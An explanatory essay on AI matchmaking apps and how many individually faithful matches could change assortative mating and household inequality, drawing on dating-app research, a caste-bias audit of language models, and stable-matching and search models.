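# AI matchmaking and its aggregate effects on social structure

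## How couples come to resemble each other, and what AI matchmakers do

In AI matchmaking, an artificial intelligence program interviews a user, searches the other users for a partner, and proposes someone to meet. Each proposal involves only two people, but couples pool their incomes and raise children, so who pairs with whom affects how unequal households are and how much advantage parents pass on to their children. The question is whether a matchmaker can serve every user well and still change society in a way nobody chose.

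If a lawyer asks for a partner who will understand long hours, an AI matchmaker might reasonably introduce another lawyer, and both might be pleased. If the same thing happens a hundred thousand times, the country will have more households with two high salaries and more with none. An AI system is *individually aligned* when it faithfully pursues what its own user wants, as the matchmaker does here. The change in households is an *aggregate effect*, meaning a change in the population that results from many matches and that no single user aimed at.

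### Where the resemblance comes from

Couples resemble each other with or without matchmaking software. In *The Rise of Online Dating and Heterogamous Marriages*, Hwang, de Paula and Yang (2026) used the American Community Survey, a large official household survey, to study 766,074 Americans who married between 2008 and 2018. Of these people, 87.7% had a spouse of the same race, and 44.2% had a spouse with the same level of education, measured on a five-level scale. *Assortative mating* means that partners resemble each other in some trait more than they would if paired at random, and *sorting* is the degree of it in a population. *Homophily* is the broader tendency of people to form ties with others like themselves, as when smokers befriend smokers.

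The obvious explanation for why couples resemble each other is that people prefer partners like themselves. A devout Catholic may want to marry a Catholic, and a vegetarian may want a partner who doesn't eat meat. Economists call this a *horizontal preference*, meaning a preference for someone who is similar to oneself or a good personal match. Because people with horizontal preferences want different partners, they mostly don't compete with each other.

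But couples can end up alike even if nobody prefers a similar partner. A *vertical preference* is one that most people share, such as for higher income, good health or good looks, so they compete for the same partners. Suppose ten men and ten women all want the richest partner they can get. The richest man and the richest woman choose each other. The second-richest man and woman would each have preferred someone richer, but those two are taken, so they pair up, and so on down to the poorest two. All ten couples are then matched by income rank. Someone who saw only the couples could not tell whether people had wanted the richest partner or one with an income like their own.

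A matchmaker that searches better can please one user without hurting the others when preferences are horizontal, but when they are vertical, finding a rich partner for one user takes that partner away from another. Most traits that interest researchers involve both kinds of preference. A graduate may want another graduate for the conversation, which is a horizontal preference, and also for the salary, which is a vertical one.

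Couples also resemble each other because universities, offices and neighbourhoods bring similar people together at the ages when they pair off. A student who doesn't care about a partner's education will probably still date another student. *Search friction* keeps such people from looking further. The term covers the time, effort and information needed to find and approach a partner, as well as the fear of rejection.

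Some evidence suggests that whom people meet affects whom they choose more than most people would guess. Hwang and colleagues cite work by Michèle Belot and Marco Francesconi, who found in British speed-dating data that who was there on a given evening often influenced daters' proposals more than their own preferences about partners' attributes did. A speed-dating proposal involves almost no commitment, so the result does not apply directly to marriage. But Hwang and colleagues also cite Edoardo Ciscato's model of the American marriage market, in which search frictions play a central part in explaining why people marry within their race.

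If meeting matters that much, a technology that makes partners easier to find could either increase or reduce sorting. It can introduce people to partners outside the circles they grew up in, but it can also help those who want someone similar find that person faster. Dating apps do both, though they differ in how much they help users find someone similar. When Hwang and colleagues checked eleven platforms in 2022, ten offered a filter for race, education or both, in some cases only to paying users, while Tinder, the largest, offered neither.

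### Measuring sorting against chance

A raw count of similar couples is hard to interpret on its own, so researchers usually compare it with the number expected from random pairing. Suppose half the people in a population are graduates and 100 couples are formed at random. Each person has an even chance of being paired with someone of the same education level, so about 50 couples will match. If a survey finds 75 matching couples out of 100, the ratio of observed to random is 75 ÷ 50, or 1.5.

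| Of 100 couples | Random pairing | Observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same education | 50 | 75 | 1.5 |
| Different education | 50 | 25 | 0.5 |

A ratio of 1 for same-education couples means no sorting on education. A ratio above 1 indicates assortative mating, and a ratio below 1 would mean that people pair with partners of a different education level more often than chance would predict.

Compared with random pairing, couples in the American sample match slightly more on education than on race, even though same-race couples are about twice as common as same-education couples. If the same people were paired at random, about 56% of couples would be the same race, because 73% of the sample is white, but only about 24% would have the same education. (This assumes that spouses have the same mix of race and education as the survey's respondents, which should be roughly right.) Same-race couples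 are therefore about 1.6 times as common as chance would produce, and same-education couples about 1.8 times.

That reversal is easy to overinterpret, because the ratio's maximum depends on how large the groups are. Even if every couple shared a race, the ratio for race could not exceed 1.8, whereas the ratio for education could exceed 4. This is one reason researchers dispute how best to measure sorting. Random matching across the whole country also ignores geography. A woman in Maine is unlikely to meet a man in Hawaii, so the ratio partly reflects where people live.

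### How couples meet now

For most of the last century, friends and relatives decided who met whom. Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen (2019), in *Disintermediating your friends*, traced how that changed in the United States. They coded about 5,400 accounts of how heterosexual couples met, written by respondents to national surveys in 2009 and 2017. Of the couples who met in 1995, 2% met online, compared with about 22% of those who met in 2009 and 39% of those who met in 2017. Same-sex couples moved online earlier and in larger proportions, and about 65% of those who met in 2017 met online.

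Almost every other route shrank. Between 1995 and 2017 the share of heterosexual couples who met through friends fell from 33% to 20%, through family from 15% to 7%, and through work from 19% to 11%. Meeting online overtook meeting through friends around 2013. Bars and restaurants appear to have gained, from 19% to 27%, but Rosenfeld and colleagues found that the whole of the rise after 2010 came from couples who had found each other online and then gone for a drink. (A couple can count under more than one heading, so the shares add up to more than 100%.)

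In the 2017 survey, 89.5% of the couples who met online had been strangers beforehand, and a third person had brought together only 3.7%, down from 11.2% in the 2009 survey. Unlike a website, a friend who introduces two people draws on a circle whose members already resemble each other, though a website may still filter whom its users see.

By 2021, the share of new American couples who met online had passed 50%, according to a Cato Institute commentary citing the Stanford data. That number probably rests on fewer couples than the earlier ones. The later survey rounds went back to the 2017 respondents, of whom 1,722 answered in 2022, and only those who had found a new partner since 2017 could add a recent meeting (Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen, 2023, *How Couples Meet and Stay Together 2017 (HCMST 2017)*).

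"Online" is also a wider category than "on a dating app". Daily Citizen's *Most American Couples Meet Online, Survey Shows* reports that Rosenfeld told The Atlantic that dating apps account for only 25% to 30% of couples, a share that has held fairly steady since 2017. The rest of the couples who met online did so through social media and other forums. Global Dating Insights' *Dating Apps Account for Over a Quarter of U.S. Marriages in 2025* reports a similar share from a survey of nearly 17,000 couples by the wedding company The Knot, in which about 27% of those marrying in 2025 had met through a dating site or app. The services that an AI matchmaker might replace or absorb therefore account for roughly a quarter of new American couples, which is a large share but only about half the headline figure.

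The share of American adults who have ever used a dating site or app is no longer growing. It was 37% in 2024, 39% in 2025 and 37% in 2026, according to SSRS's *The Public and Online Dating 2026 Topline* (2026). About half of adults under 50 have tried one, but far fewer are current users. SSRS (2026) found that 10% of people aged 18 to 29 and 8% of those aged 30 to 49 currently use one.

### The AI matchmakers of 2026

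Dating services went through two generations before AI matchmakers arrived. In *What Happens When Dating Goes Online*, Ershov, Fong and Yildirim (2026) compare the two by the size of the pool, the effort of searching it, and how much a profile reveals about compatibility. The websites of the late 1990s and 2000s required a lot of effort from users. eHarmony, for example, built profiles from a 258-question questionnaire and used the answers to suggest matches. The phone apps that followed, such as Tinder, dropped the questionnaire. Users put up some photographs in a few minutes and then judged profiles one at a time, swiping right for yes and left for no. The pool grew and searching became easy, but users probably learned less from each profile.

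Many users have tired of this. Marketplace's *Dating apps are refocusing in hopes of regaining users* (2026) reports that worldwide revenue from dating apps fell in 2025 for the first time. The companies have turned to AI, among other things, to win people back.

The new app Known, described in *AI Dating App* (Song, 2026), goes furthest from swiping. An AI voice calls the user for an interview of about 30 minutes, first about work and hobbies, then about past relationships, religious views and the kind of partner the user hopes for. The software analyses hesitations, intonation and laughter as well as words. The user uploads photographs and waits for the app to propose a match. If both people agree to meet, for a fee of $15, the app chooses the time and restaurant and books the table. They can't message each other until the morning of the date.

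There are very few accounts from users, and they are mixed. A woman in San Diego said her first match was someone she might have rejected on Hinge, a conventional app, but they turned out to have a lot in common. That match did not lead to a relationship, but she talked to her second match for four hours and saw him again. South China Morning Post's *No more swiping* (2026) follows a woman in San Francisco who spoke to the AI for about 15 minutes, waited weeks, and received one match with a written summary of why the two might be compatible. He was not her type, and she was not keen to pay $15 to meet him.

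Ditto does something similar for students. The Daily Nexus, a student newspaper, reports that two University of California, Berkeley dropouts launched it in early 2025 and that it admits only people with a university or college email address. Users describe the type of person they want to date, and the service arranges the date without any swiping or messaging beforehand. It was open to students at three Californian universities when KTVU published *UC Berkeley dropouts launch dating service to 'kill Tinder with AI'*.

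A third start-up, Overtone, comes from Justin McLeod, the founder of Hinge. Fullerton (2026), in *Dating Appdates (Aug '26)*, reports that it had raised $18 million, some of it from Hinge's owner, Match Group, and planned to open in a few places later in 2026. In August it had a waiting list but had disclosed little beyond a promise of "highly curated introductions" by voice.

The large apps have been more cautious. Hinge has an AI feature that suggests ways to open a conversation but doesn't change how users choose partners. Grindr, an app mainly for gay men, goes further with Edge, a tier that evaluates how compatible two profiles are and recommends dates. Edge costs $120 a month, while most add-ons in the industry cost $15 to $50. Bumble planned to replace swiping with AI matching in selected markets during 2026, according to the Cato Institute commentary. Meta offers an assistant on Facebook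 Dating that helps users improve their profiles.

AI matchmakers are very unlikely to have changed the make-up of a country's couples yet, because few people seem to use them. Song gives no user count for Known, and Ditto began on a handful of campuses. A wait of weeks for a single match suggests a small pool of users, although it could also reflect a selective algorithm. Fewer than 10% of Grindr's users pay for any subscription, according to Marketplace, so the share paying $120 a month is presumably much smaller. By comparison, Tinder had more than 75 million monthly users by 2022, according to *Is swiping right dead* (Wilkes, 2026).

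AI matchmakers are less new than their founders suggest. eHarmony sold roughly the same thing, a long interview followed by a suggested match, and relatives did much the same before that. But the program now does more of the choosing. On a swiping app, the user still looks through hundreds of faces and decides whom to reject. On Known or Ditto, the user sees one person, picked by the program, and never learns who else was in the pool. Who these users meet now depends on a company's software, where it used to depend on friends, offices and neighbourhoods.

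An AI matchmaker estimates a user's preferences from what the user says and does, then uses that estimate to choose introductions. Once enough people have accepted or declined their introductions, a pattern forms of who pairs with whom. This pattern helps determine how income is spread across households. Households in turn shape *persistence*, which is how strongly children's social or economic position follows that of their parents. Similar software can also introduce friends and colleagues, and so affect social networks well beyond marriage. Whether the resulting pattern is worth correcting is a matter of judgement, as is who, if anyone, should weigh that question.

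## What it means for a matchmaker to serve one user's preferences

Suppose Ruth, a white woman in Chicago, tells a dating app that she has no racial preference. Over the next six months, 40 white men and 40 Black men write to her, and she replies to 20 of the white men and 5 of the Black men. A matchmaker trying to serve Ruth faithfully could go by what she said or by what she did, and the choice would affect which men it introduced her to.

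Ruth's *stated preference* is what she told the app. A matchmaker that follows it ignores race and chooses men on other grounds, such as age, distance and whether they want children. If Black and white men suit her equally well on those grounds, she will see about equal numbers of each.

Her *revealed preference* is what her clicks and replies show. She replied to 50% of the white men and 12.5% of the Black men. Software that learns from her replies would estimate that she is four times as likely to answer a white man as a Black man, and would show her very few Black men.

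Replies can mislead, though. If most of the Black men who wrote to Ruth lived an hour away and the software had no data on distance, it would mistake her reluctance to make the drive for a racial preference. Ruth may also ignore men she likes because she expects them to lose interest. And she can reply only to men the app showed her profile to.

Ruth's *reflective preference* is what she would endorse if she saw the pattern in her replies and had time to think about it. She might be dismayed and ask to see more Black men than her replies would justify. She might realise that she had been picking men from her own church, nearly all of whom are white, and ask the app to match on church and ignore race. Or she might be comfortable with the pattern. Nobody can tell without asking her, and a company that guesses may serve its own idea of what she ought to want.

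Stated preferences differ from actual liking on other traits too. Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues (2024), in *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*, asked 10,358 people in 43 countries how much they wanted each of 35 traits in an ideal partner. The same people then rated a real partner or potential partner. Women ranked "sexy" 23rd among the traits they wanted, but it ranked 5th by how closely it tracked their actual liking. "Financially secure" fell from 17th to 25th. The second ranking isn't necessarily a more accurate measure of what women want, because liking someone may also make them seem sexier.

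### Coffee Meets Bagel and "no preference"

The dating app Coffee Meets Bagel, which sent each user one suggested partner a day, has already had to decide what to do with a user like Ruth. In 2016 BuzzFeed News reported that an Arab woman had chosen "no preference" for ethnicity on the app, yet the men she received all appeared to be Arab or Muslim. When she complained, customer service confirmed that the system worked this way. She had meant "no preference" as a request for variety, but the software treated it as permission to show her anyone, even the same group every day.

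Customer service also told her that, according to the company's data, users who state no preference still tend to prefer their own ethnicity. Dawoon Kang, one of the founders, defended the practice, saying that until the app had enough information about a user, it relied on data about everyone to "maximize your connection rate".

The men's preferences mattered as well. Customer service said the app would show her men who strongly preferred women of her ethnicity. Arab women were a minority on the app, so if some Arab men asked to see only Arab women, the software might show them every Arab woman who hadn't objected.

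The company's own replies confirm that the practice existed. *Incident 280* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, also records that the founder acknowledged and justified it. It is much less clear how many users were affected. The evidence comes from the woman who complained, a few of the reporter's friends and colleagues, and one other journalist. Some of it doesn't fit the company's explanation that users prefer their own ethnicity, because white women who had stated no preference reported seeing mostly Asian men. Perhaps users with no stated preference are sent people whom other users have excluded.

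If Ruth had joined this app, it would probably have shown her white men from the first day, before she had replied to anyone. It would have replaced her stated preference with the revealed preferences of other people. A few months later, her own replies would have seemed to confirm the app's guess, because it would have shown her hardly anyone else.

### How a reciprocal recommender ranks people

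Software that recommends films has to predict only whether the viewer will like them, but a dating service has to predict whether two people will each choose the other. Software that does this is called a *reciprocal recommender*.

The software estimates the chance that Ruth would like a man named Sam by comparing him with the men she has accepted and declined, and by checking how women with histories similar to hers responded to him. It uses the same method to estimate the chance that Sam would like Ruth. Multiplying the two gives the chance that both say yes, provided that neither answer depends on the other. The software repeats this for every man in the pool and puts the man with the highest score at the top of Ruth's list.

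Averaging the two chances would work badly. A pair with chances of 0.9 and 0.1 has the same average as a pair with 0.5 and 0.5, but the first pair has a 9% chance of matching and the second has 25%.

Here are invented numbers for three men. Tom and Joe are white, and Sam is Black.

| Man | He likes Ruth | Ruth likes him (from her replies) | Match | Ruth likes him (race left out) | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
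| Tom | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Joe | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Sam | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

If the software goes by Ruth's replies, it introduces her to Joe. If it follows what she said and leaves race out, it introduces her to Sam. She would like Tom best either way, but he comes last both times because he probably wouldn't like her. To follow her reflective preference, the software would need a new column based on what she said after seeing the pattern. If she asked it to match on church, its choice would depend on which of the three men goes to hers.

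Even if the matchmaker leaves race out of Ruth's preferences, race still affects her matches through the men's preferences. If Joe replies only to white women, his estimated chance of liking Ruth is higher, which moves him up her list. A user who states no preference is therefore still subject to other users' preferences, as the Arab woman on Coffee Meets Bagel discovered.

### What language models add

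A recommender that learns from replies has almost no information about a new user. Language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can fill that gap with an interview like Known's. Unlike a system that only counts clicks, an interviewer can also tell Ruth that she replies mostly to white men and ask whether she wants it to take that into account. Being able to learn users' reflective preferences by asking is probably the best reason to think that an AI matchmaker could serve them more faithfully than a swiping app does.

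An interview also lets software infer things the user never said. Known already analyses hesitations and laughter. A language model could probably guess Ruth's class and race from her accent, schooling and neighbourhood, so deleting the question about race would not keep race out of the matching.

Some researchers go further and simulate the date. *Love First, Know Later* (Shang, Yan and Liu, 2025) uses a language model to play both people from their profiles, raise topics and track how each person's mood changes. Another language model then reads the conversation and rates it from each person's point of view and from an outsider's. The researchers fit a simple formula to the decisions of real daters and use it to turn the ratings into a compatibility score. For long-term relationships, they simulate a few decisive moments, such as a conflict over careers or a decision about children, because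 they can't simulate years of daily life.

*CogniPair* (2025) describes a similar system, in which each user's simulated stand-in has separate components for emotion, memory, planning, social norms and attraction. The program selects pairs that look compatible, runs many of their simulated speed dates in parallel and evaluates each conversation. Because it selects pairs first, a pair that looks incompatible never gets a simulated date, even if the date might have gone well.

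Software could also negotiate for its user. Ruth's agent would question Sam's agent, each would decide whether its own user would want to meet, and Ruth and Sam would hear about the match only if both agents agreed. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), a study of language models that act for people in matching markets, says that such an agent has to reflect the preferences and beliefs of the particular person it represents, not just behave like a typical human. That is hard to do after a 30-minute interview. If Ruth never mentioned race, her agent might assume she wants what white women in Chicago usually want, and she would get the same kind of matches that Coffee Meets Bagel would have given her.

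### Can software predict fit before two people meet?

Most people who pay a matchmaker hope to meet someone who suits them in particular. *Fit* is how well two people suit each other beyond what their general desirability and shared group explain. If Ruth likes Sam because most women like him, or because he belongs to her church, that isn't fit.

*Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (Joel, Eastwick and Finkel, 2017) tested whether machine learning could predict romantic desire. The researchers recruited 350 undergraduates for two rounds of speed dating, in 2005 and 2007. The students first completed a half-hour questionnaire about their personality, values, looks and ideal partner, which produced more than 100 measures of each person. A week or two later each student went on about twelve four-minute dates and rated how much they desired each partner.

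Differences in how much students liked others in general accounted for 12% to 14% of the variation in desire, and differences in how much others generally liked them accounted for 23% to 26%. The largest share, about 35%, was a student's desire for a particular partner beyond both of these tendencies. This share is close to a measure of fit, since the students were all about the same age and at the same stage of life. The rest of the variation was measurement error.

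The researchers then used random forests, a method that combines thousands of decision trees and can detect combinations of traits that nobody thought to look for.

| What the questionnaires had to predict | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| How much a student desired others in general | 5% to 18% |
| How much others desired the student in general | 18% to 27% |
| A man's desire for a particular woman | −4.6% to −0.2% |
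| A woman's desire for a particular man | −2.7% to 1.3% |

A negative figure means the predictions were worse than guessing the average for every couple. The questionnaires partly predicted who would be popular, but they were useless for predicting who would especially like whom.

Joel and colleagues checked whether their method could find fit at all. When they gave it the students' impressions from just after each date, it explained 16% to 29% of the desire for particular partners. That check is weaker than it sounds, because the best predictor was a feeling of chemistry, which is nearly the same thing as desire. A better check used artificial data in which the researchers had made desire depend on combinations of the two people's traits, and the method found those combinations.

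The study is not conclusive. If fit consists of thousands of tiny effects, 350 students are far too few to detect them. The study also measured only four minutes of attraction, so a matchmaker that can't predict whom Ruth will fancy on Friday might still be able to predict whom she could live with in a marriage.

The much larger 43-country study found a little more. Eastwick and colleagues measured how closely each partner matched the person's own ideals and how closely they matched the average person's. When both were in the same calculation, the average ideals predicted liking about three times as strongly as the person's own (standardised effects of 0.34 and 0.11). They estimate that a person's own ideals, across all 35 traits, may explain 2% to 4% of compatibility. Even that is probably too high for a matchmaker, because people rated their partners' traits, and the effects would likely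 shrink if the partners rated themselves.

Ideals mattered most for traits on which people disagree. The effect for religiousness was 0.13, compared with an average of 0.04 for single traits. So it makes sense for a matchmaker to ask Ruth about religion, although pairing people by religion relies on a shared group rather than fit.

A smaller group in the same study described their ideals while single and rated a potential partner about three and a half months later, when they were still single. Their earlier ideals did not predict at all how much they liked that person. This is the most worrying result for AI matchmaking, because users are in a very similar position when they give an interview, wait, and then meet a stranger. Eastwick and colleagues don't know why this happened, and ideals did predict liking among people who had found a partner in the meantime.

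Language models have not clearly done better. Shang and colleagues tested their simulated dates against records of real speed dates. They measured how often the software ranked a randomly chosen pair who matched above a randomly chosen pair who didn't, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The best version of the simulation scored 0.60, while logistic regression, a standard statistical method that needs no language model, scored 0.61. On another measure of accuracy, the simulation led 0.67 to 0.66. Some of this modest success may have come from identifying popular people, because the test did not separate popularity from fit.

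Shang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, their matches approach the best possible ones as the simulated people come to behave like the real ones. Getting the simulated people to behave that way is the hard part. A simulated Ruth built from a profile may talk fluently and still respond to Sam quite differently from the real Ruth.

Language models can infer a little about how well a date went from its conversation. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Verbal Indicators of Romantic Attraction?*, Matz, Peters and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT and Claude 3 judge the conversations from 964 speed dates. The models' predictions correlated with measures of the dates' success at 0.12 to 0.23, explaining about 5% of the variation at best. Because this method requires a conversation, an app could use it to learn from its users' past dates but not to choose those dates in the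 first place.

How well two people fit is probably almost impossible to predict before they meet, at least from the information researchers have tried so far. Current models are stronger than the ones in these tests, and half an hour of speech contains more information than a questionnaire. But if attraction arises from the conversation itself, even a better model won't be able to predict it from profiles. A company that disagrees could introduce some users to the person it predicts will fit them best and others to someone equally desirable in general, without telling anyone which they got, and compare how the dates went.

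### What the matchmaker uses instead

A matchmaker that can't tell how well two people would suit each other still has to rank candidates, so it will use the traits it can observe, mainly education, age, looks and income. Ruth would then get much the same list as every other woman her age in Chicago, even if each name came with a personal summary. How much this changes sorting has to be calculated, but it pushes users of a service that promises personal matches towards competing for the same partners, as vertical preferences do.

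Language models can rank this way. *From Preference to Reciprocity* (2026) simulates a dating market in which language models play the daters and score each other's desirability. When the models played men, the overall scores they gave tracked appearance most closely. When they played women, housing, income and education mattered more. The researchers had given the models preferences meant to resemble human ones, so the result doesn't show that a model would use these criteria unprompted.

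Audits can show whether a model also favours particular groups by changing only one trait in a profile and comparing the model's answers. The evidence on race is thin. *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction* (2024) replaced characters' names with ones typical of different races and genders, then tested how well two older models, Llama 2 and Mistral, predicted which characters were romantically involved. Recognising a couple is a different task from choosing a partner for Ruth.

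A much closer test concerns caste, the hereditary ranking that still governs most marriages in India. In a 2012 survey, only about 5% of marriages there were between people of different castes. In *Sima AIunty*, Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026) took 200 profiles from the matrimonial site Shaadi.com and made 25 versions of each, combining five castes with five income levels. Five language models then took the point of view of a 25-year-old of a given caste and rated every version out of ten for social acceptance, cultural compatibility and the stability of the marriage.

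The three most widely used models strongly favoured matches within a caste. When GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, judged matches from the perspective of a Brahmin man (the highest caste), a Brahmin woman scored an estimated 9.76 for social acceptance. A woman from the next caste down scored 7.08, and a Dalit woman, from the lowest-ranked group, scored 6.45. Income hardly mattered by comparison. Moving a woman from the highest income band to the lowest lowered her score by only 0.27 points.

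Class mattered more in ratings of marital stability. From a woman's point of view, a man being in the lowest income band lowered the stability rating by 1.11 points, slightly more than the 0.95 points a Brahmin woman's match lost by coming from the next caste down. A matchmaker that uses its model to predict which couples will last could therefore sort people by income more than one that predicts which couples their families will accept.

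Among the models tested, Gemini's ratings fell most steeply as the distance between castes grew. A very small version of Qwen gave no bonus for sharing a caste but still rated Dalits lower on social acceptance and cultural compatibility. BharatGPT, which its developers adapted for India, also gave Dalits lower ratings.

The prompt makes these results hard to interpret. It described the person choosing as "open to love" but from "a traditional family", so a high mark for a same-caste match might accurately reflect what such a family would say, but it could still be wrong for a user who disagrees with the family. Coffee Meets Bagel similarly used a group's habits to fill in what it didn't know about one woman.

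Naik and colleagues also tried telling the models to ignore caste and avoid prejudice. The gap between same-caste and cross-caste ratings in Llama 4 fell by about a third, from 1.61 points to 1.08 when the model took a man's perspective and from 1.41 to 0.93 when it took a woman's. In BharatGPT, the gap fell from 0.53 to 0.16 from a woman's perspective and didn't change from a man's. But the prompts still included the traditional family, so they told the models both to disregard caste and to judge the match as someone whose family probably cared about it.

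## From many individual choices to one population pattern

If a matchmaker gives Ruth and thousands of other women much the same list, the few men at the top can't marry all of them. Who ends up with whom depends on everyone's preferences at once and on how easily people find each other.

### Stable matching

A set of marriages is *stable* if no man and woman who are married to other people would both rather be married to each other. Such a pair could leave their spouses and both be better off. *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (Gale and Shapley 1962, reprinted 2013) proves that a stable set always exists when people are matched across two sides, such as men and women. Here is one of the paper's examples, with names in place of letters.

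| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | Anna | Bea | Carmen |
| Omar | Bea | Carmen | Anna |
| Luis | Carmen | Anna | Bea |
| Anna | Omar | Luis | Paul |
| Bea | Luis | Paul | Omar |
| Carmen | Paul | Omar | Luis |

Suppose the men propose. Each asks his first choice, and no woman gets two offers, so the matching ends after one round. Paul marries Anna, Omar marries Bea and Luis marries Carmen. Every woman gets her last choice, yet the marriages are stable. Anna, for example, would rather have Omar, but he already has the woman he likes best.

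If the women propose, each woman gets her first choice and each man gets his last. This arrangement is also stable, as is a third in which all six get their second choice. The remaining three arrangements are unstable. For example, if Paul married Anna, Omar married Carmen and Luis married Bea, then Luis and Anna would prefer each other to their spouses.

Most markets need more than one round. A woman with several offers turns down all but her favorite, and keeps him waiting without accepting him. The men she turned down ask their next choices, and any woman can drop the man she is keeping if a better one asks. Once every woman has an offer, each marries the man she has kept waiting. No man and woman will then both prefer each other to their spouses. If John prefers Mary to his wife, he must have asked Mary earlier, and she must have turned him down for someone she liked better.

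Gale and Shapley also proved that everyone on the proposing side does at least as well as in any other stable arrangement. So a matchmaker that respects all six people's rankings still has to choose whom to favour. If its software always approached women on men's behalf, it could favour the men in every match without misreading anybody's preferences.

The guarantee of stability fails when everyone is in a single pool, as on an app for gay men or one that introduces friends. In Gale and Shapley's example, four people need to form two pairs. A likes B best, B likes C best, C likes A best, and all three rank D last. Whoever is paired with D will want to leave, and one of the other two will always be willing to switch partners to be with that person.

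### When like pairs with like

In 1973, the economist Gary Becker worked out when partners in stable couples will resemble each other, assuming that people can find each other without effort or expense. His answer depends on whether partners can share what they gain from the marriage.

If they can't share it, everyone only has to prefer a higher-ranked partner for couples to match by rank, as the ten couples did in the earlier income example.

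If partners can share the value of their household, a low earner can compete for a high earner by offering something in return, such as doing most of the housework. Who pairs with whom then depends on the total value of each possible household. Suppose a household of two high earners is worth 10, one of two low earners is worth 4, and a mixed one is worth 6. Two matched households are worth 14 together and two mixed ones only 12, so high earners pair with each other, as do low earners. If a mixed household were worth 8, perhaps because one partner's salary let the other look after the children, two of them would be worth 16, and high earners would pair with low earners.

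Economists call the traits complements in the first case and substitutes in the second. *Gary Becker's contribution to the economics of matching and marriage* explains that couples can be alike in some traits and not in others, depending on how each trait affects the household.

Real marriages fall between the two cases. Couples bargain over who does the dishes and where to live. But Smith (2006), in *The Marriage Model with Search Frictions*, points out that when one person wants a match or a break-up and the other doesn't, the two must have been unable to share the gains completely. Otherwise they would have either struck a deal or agreed that the match wasn't worth having.

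### How costly search divides a market into classes

In Becker's model, people don't have to search for a partner. *Marriage and Class* (Burdett and Coles, 1997) adds search to a market in which partners can't share their gains. Singles meet at random, one at a time, and decide whether to accept the person they've met or wait for someone better.

*Long-Term Partnership Formation*, a later survey by the economists Burdett and Coles, describes the simplest version of the model, in which each person has a level of charm and cares only about the partner's. Every man would accept the most charming woman, but finding the most charming man could take her years, so she sets a minimum level of charm and accepts the first man who meets it. The most charming man does the same.

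A woman who only just meets that man's minimum would be accepted by every other man too. She has the same prospects as the most charming woman, so she sets the same minimum. All the women who meet his minimum and all the men who meet hers therefore marry only each other and form the top class. The people below can't marry into that class, so they reason the same way among themselves and form a second class, then a third, although nobody in the model wants classes or knows about them.

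Invented numbers show how much the speed of meeting matters. Suppose there are only two kinds of people, more and less desirable, and that marrying a more desirable person is worth 11 a year and a less desirable one 10. People value a benefit 5% less for each year they have to wait for it. By Burdett and Coles's formula, desirable people hold out for each other only if they meet another desirable single more often than

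0.05 × 10 ÷ (11 − 10) = 0.5 times a year,

which is once every two years. If they meet one every three years, they marry whoever comes along first, and there is no sorting at all. If an app raises that to one a month, they reject everyone less desirable, and sorting is complete. Their preferences haven't changed, and they still think a desirable partner is only 10% better.

The classes are probably an artefact of a special assumption, that everyone gains in the same proportion from a better partner. Smith showed that they appear only under this assumption, and he knew of no documented case of a market that splits into sealed classes. Without the assumption, Becker's result can even fail when people have to search for partners. Suppose a high-ranked person gets 12 from a high-ranked partner and 10 from a low-ranked one, while a low-ranked person gets 2 and 1. The high-ranked person gains more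 from a better partner in absolute terms (2 compared with 1) but much less in proportion (20% compared with 100%). The high-ranked person also loses a lot by waiting, and so may settle sooner than the low-ranked person would. Higher-ranked people are choosier in general only if the proportional gain rises with rank.

### What happens as search gets easier

With vertical preferences, the charm model predicts that as people meet faster, the classes become smaller and more numerous. A perfect matchmaker would reproduce Becker's ranking, in which the highest-ranked woman marries the highest-ranked man, the second marries the second, and so on.

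Horizontal preferences can increase or reduce sorting. If Catholics want Catholics and Hindus want Hindus, easier search helps them find each other, and sorting rises towards 100%. But if people want someone who suits them personally, and such people are equally common in every group, easier search lets them look beyond whoever is nearby. Burdett and Coles describe a version in which nobody is more desirable than anyone else and each meeting is an independent random draw. When people meet potential partners faster, they become pickier, but no classes form because everyone has the same prospects.

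Search is also not entirely random in practice. In a model by Cheremukhin and colleagues, people choose how carefully to target their search, so the market falls between one where people meet by chance and one where they have full information about everyone.

Most users want a partner who is from their own group and suits them personally, so the matches they get depend on which of these two qualities the matchmaker can detect.

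### A worked example

In this invented example, a population has two groups of equal size. Ruth's matchmaker compares one candidate from each group and picks the one with the higher score. The score is the candidate's fit with Ruth, plus a bonus *a* if he belongs to her group.

Fit varies from person to person along a Gumbel curve, a lopsided bell curve that economists often use in models of choice because it gives a simple formula. The number *s* measures how widely fit varies, as far as the chooser can see. If Ruth would get on wonderfully with one man and terribly with another, but the matchmaker can't tell them apart, *s* is close to zero.

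The chance that the matchmaker picks the man from Ruth's own group is

e^(a/s) ÷ (1 + e^(a/s)).

Let *a* be ln 3, or about 1.1, which makes the odds three to one when *s* is 1.

| Visible spread of fit (*s*) | Partner from own group | Ratio to random pairing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 1.8 |
| 1 | 75% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 63% | 1.3 |

Ruth's preference for her own group is the same in every row. If the matchmaker detects half as much variation in fit, the share of same-group partners rises from 75% to 90%. If it detects twice as much, the share falls to about 63%. The share depends only on the ratio of *a* to *s*, so detecting less variation in fit has the same effect as a stronger preference for one's own group.

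The evidence on predicting fit therefore matters for society as well as for the user. If a matchmaker can predict fit no better than Joel and colleagues could, *s* is very small, and even a weak preference for one's own group will decide nearly every introduction. Better prediction would reduce sorting without users having to change what they want. An app could also reduce sorting by letting people meet more candidates in person, where they can judge fit for themselves.

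The example ignores whether the man Ruth's matchmaker picks would want her. Suppose that men and women each say yes to someone from their own group three times as often as to someone from the other. If they decide independently, a mutual yes is nine times as common within a group as across groups. With equal numbers of within-group and cross-group introductions, 90% of matches are then within a group, compared with 75% if only one person's choice counted. A reciprocal recommender, which multiplies the two people's chances of saying yes, would amplify the preference in its rankings in the same way.

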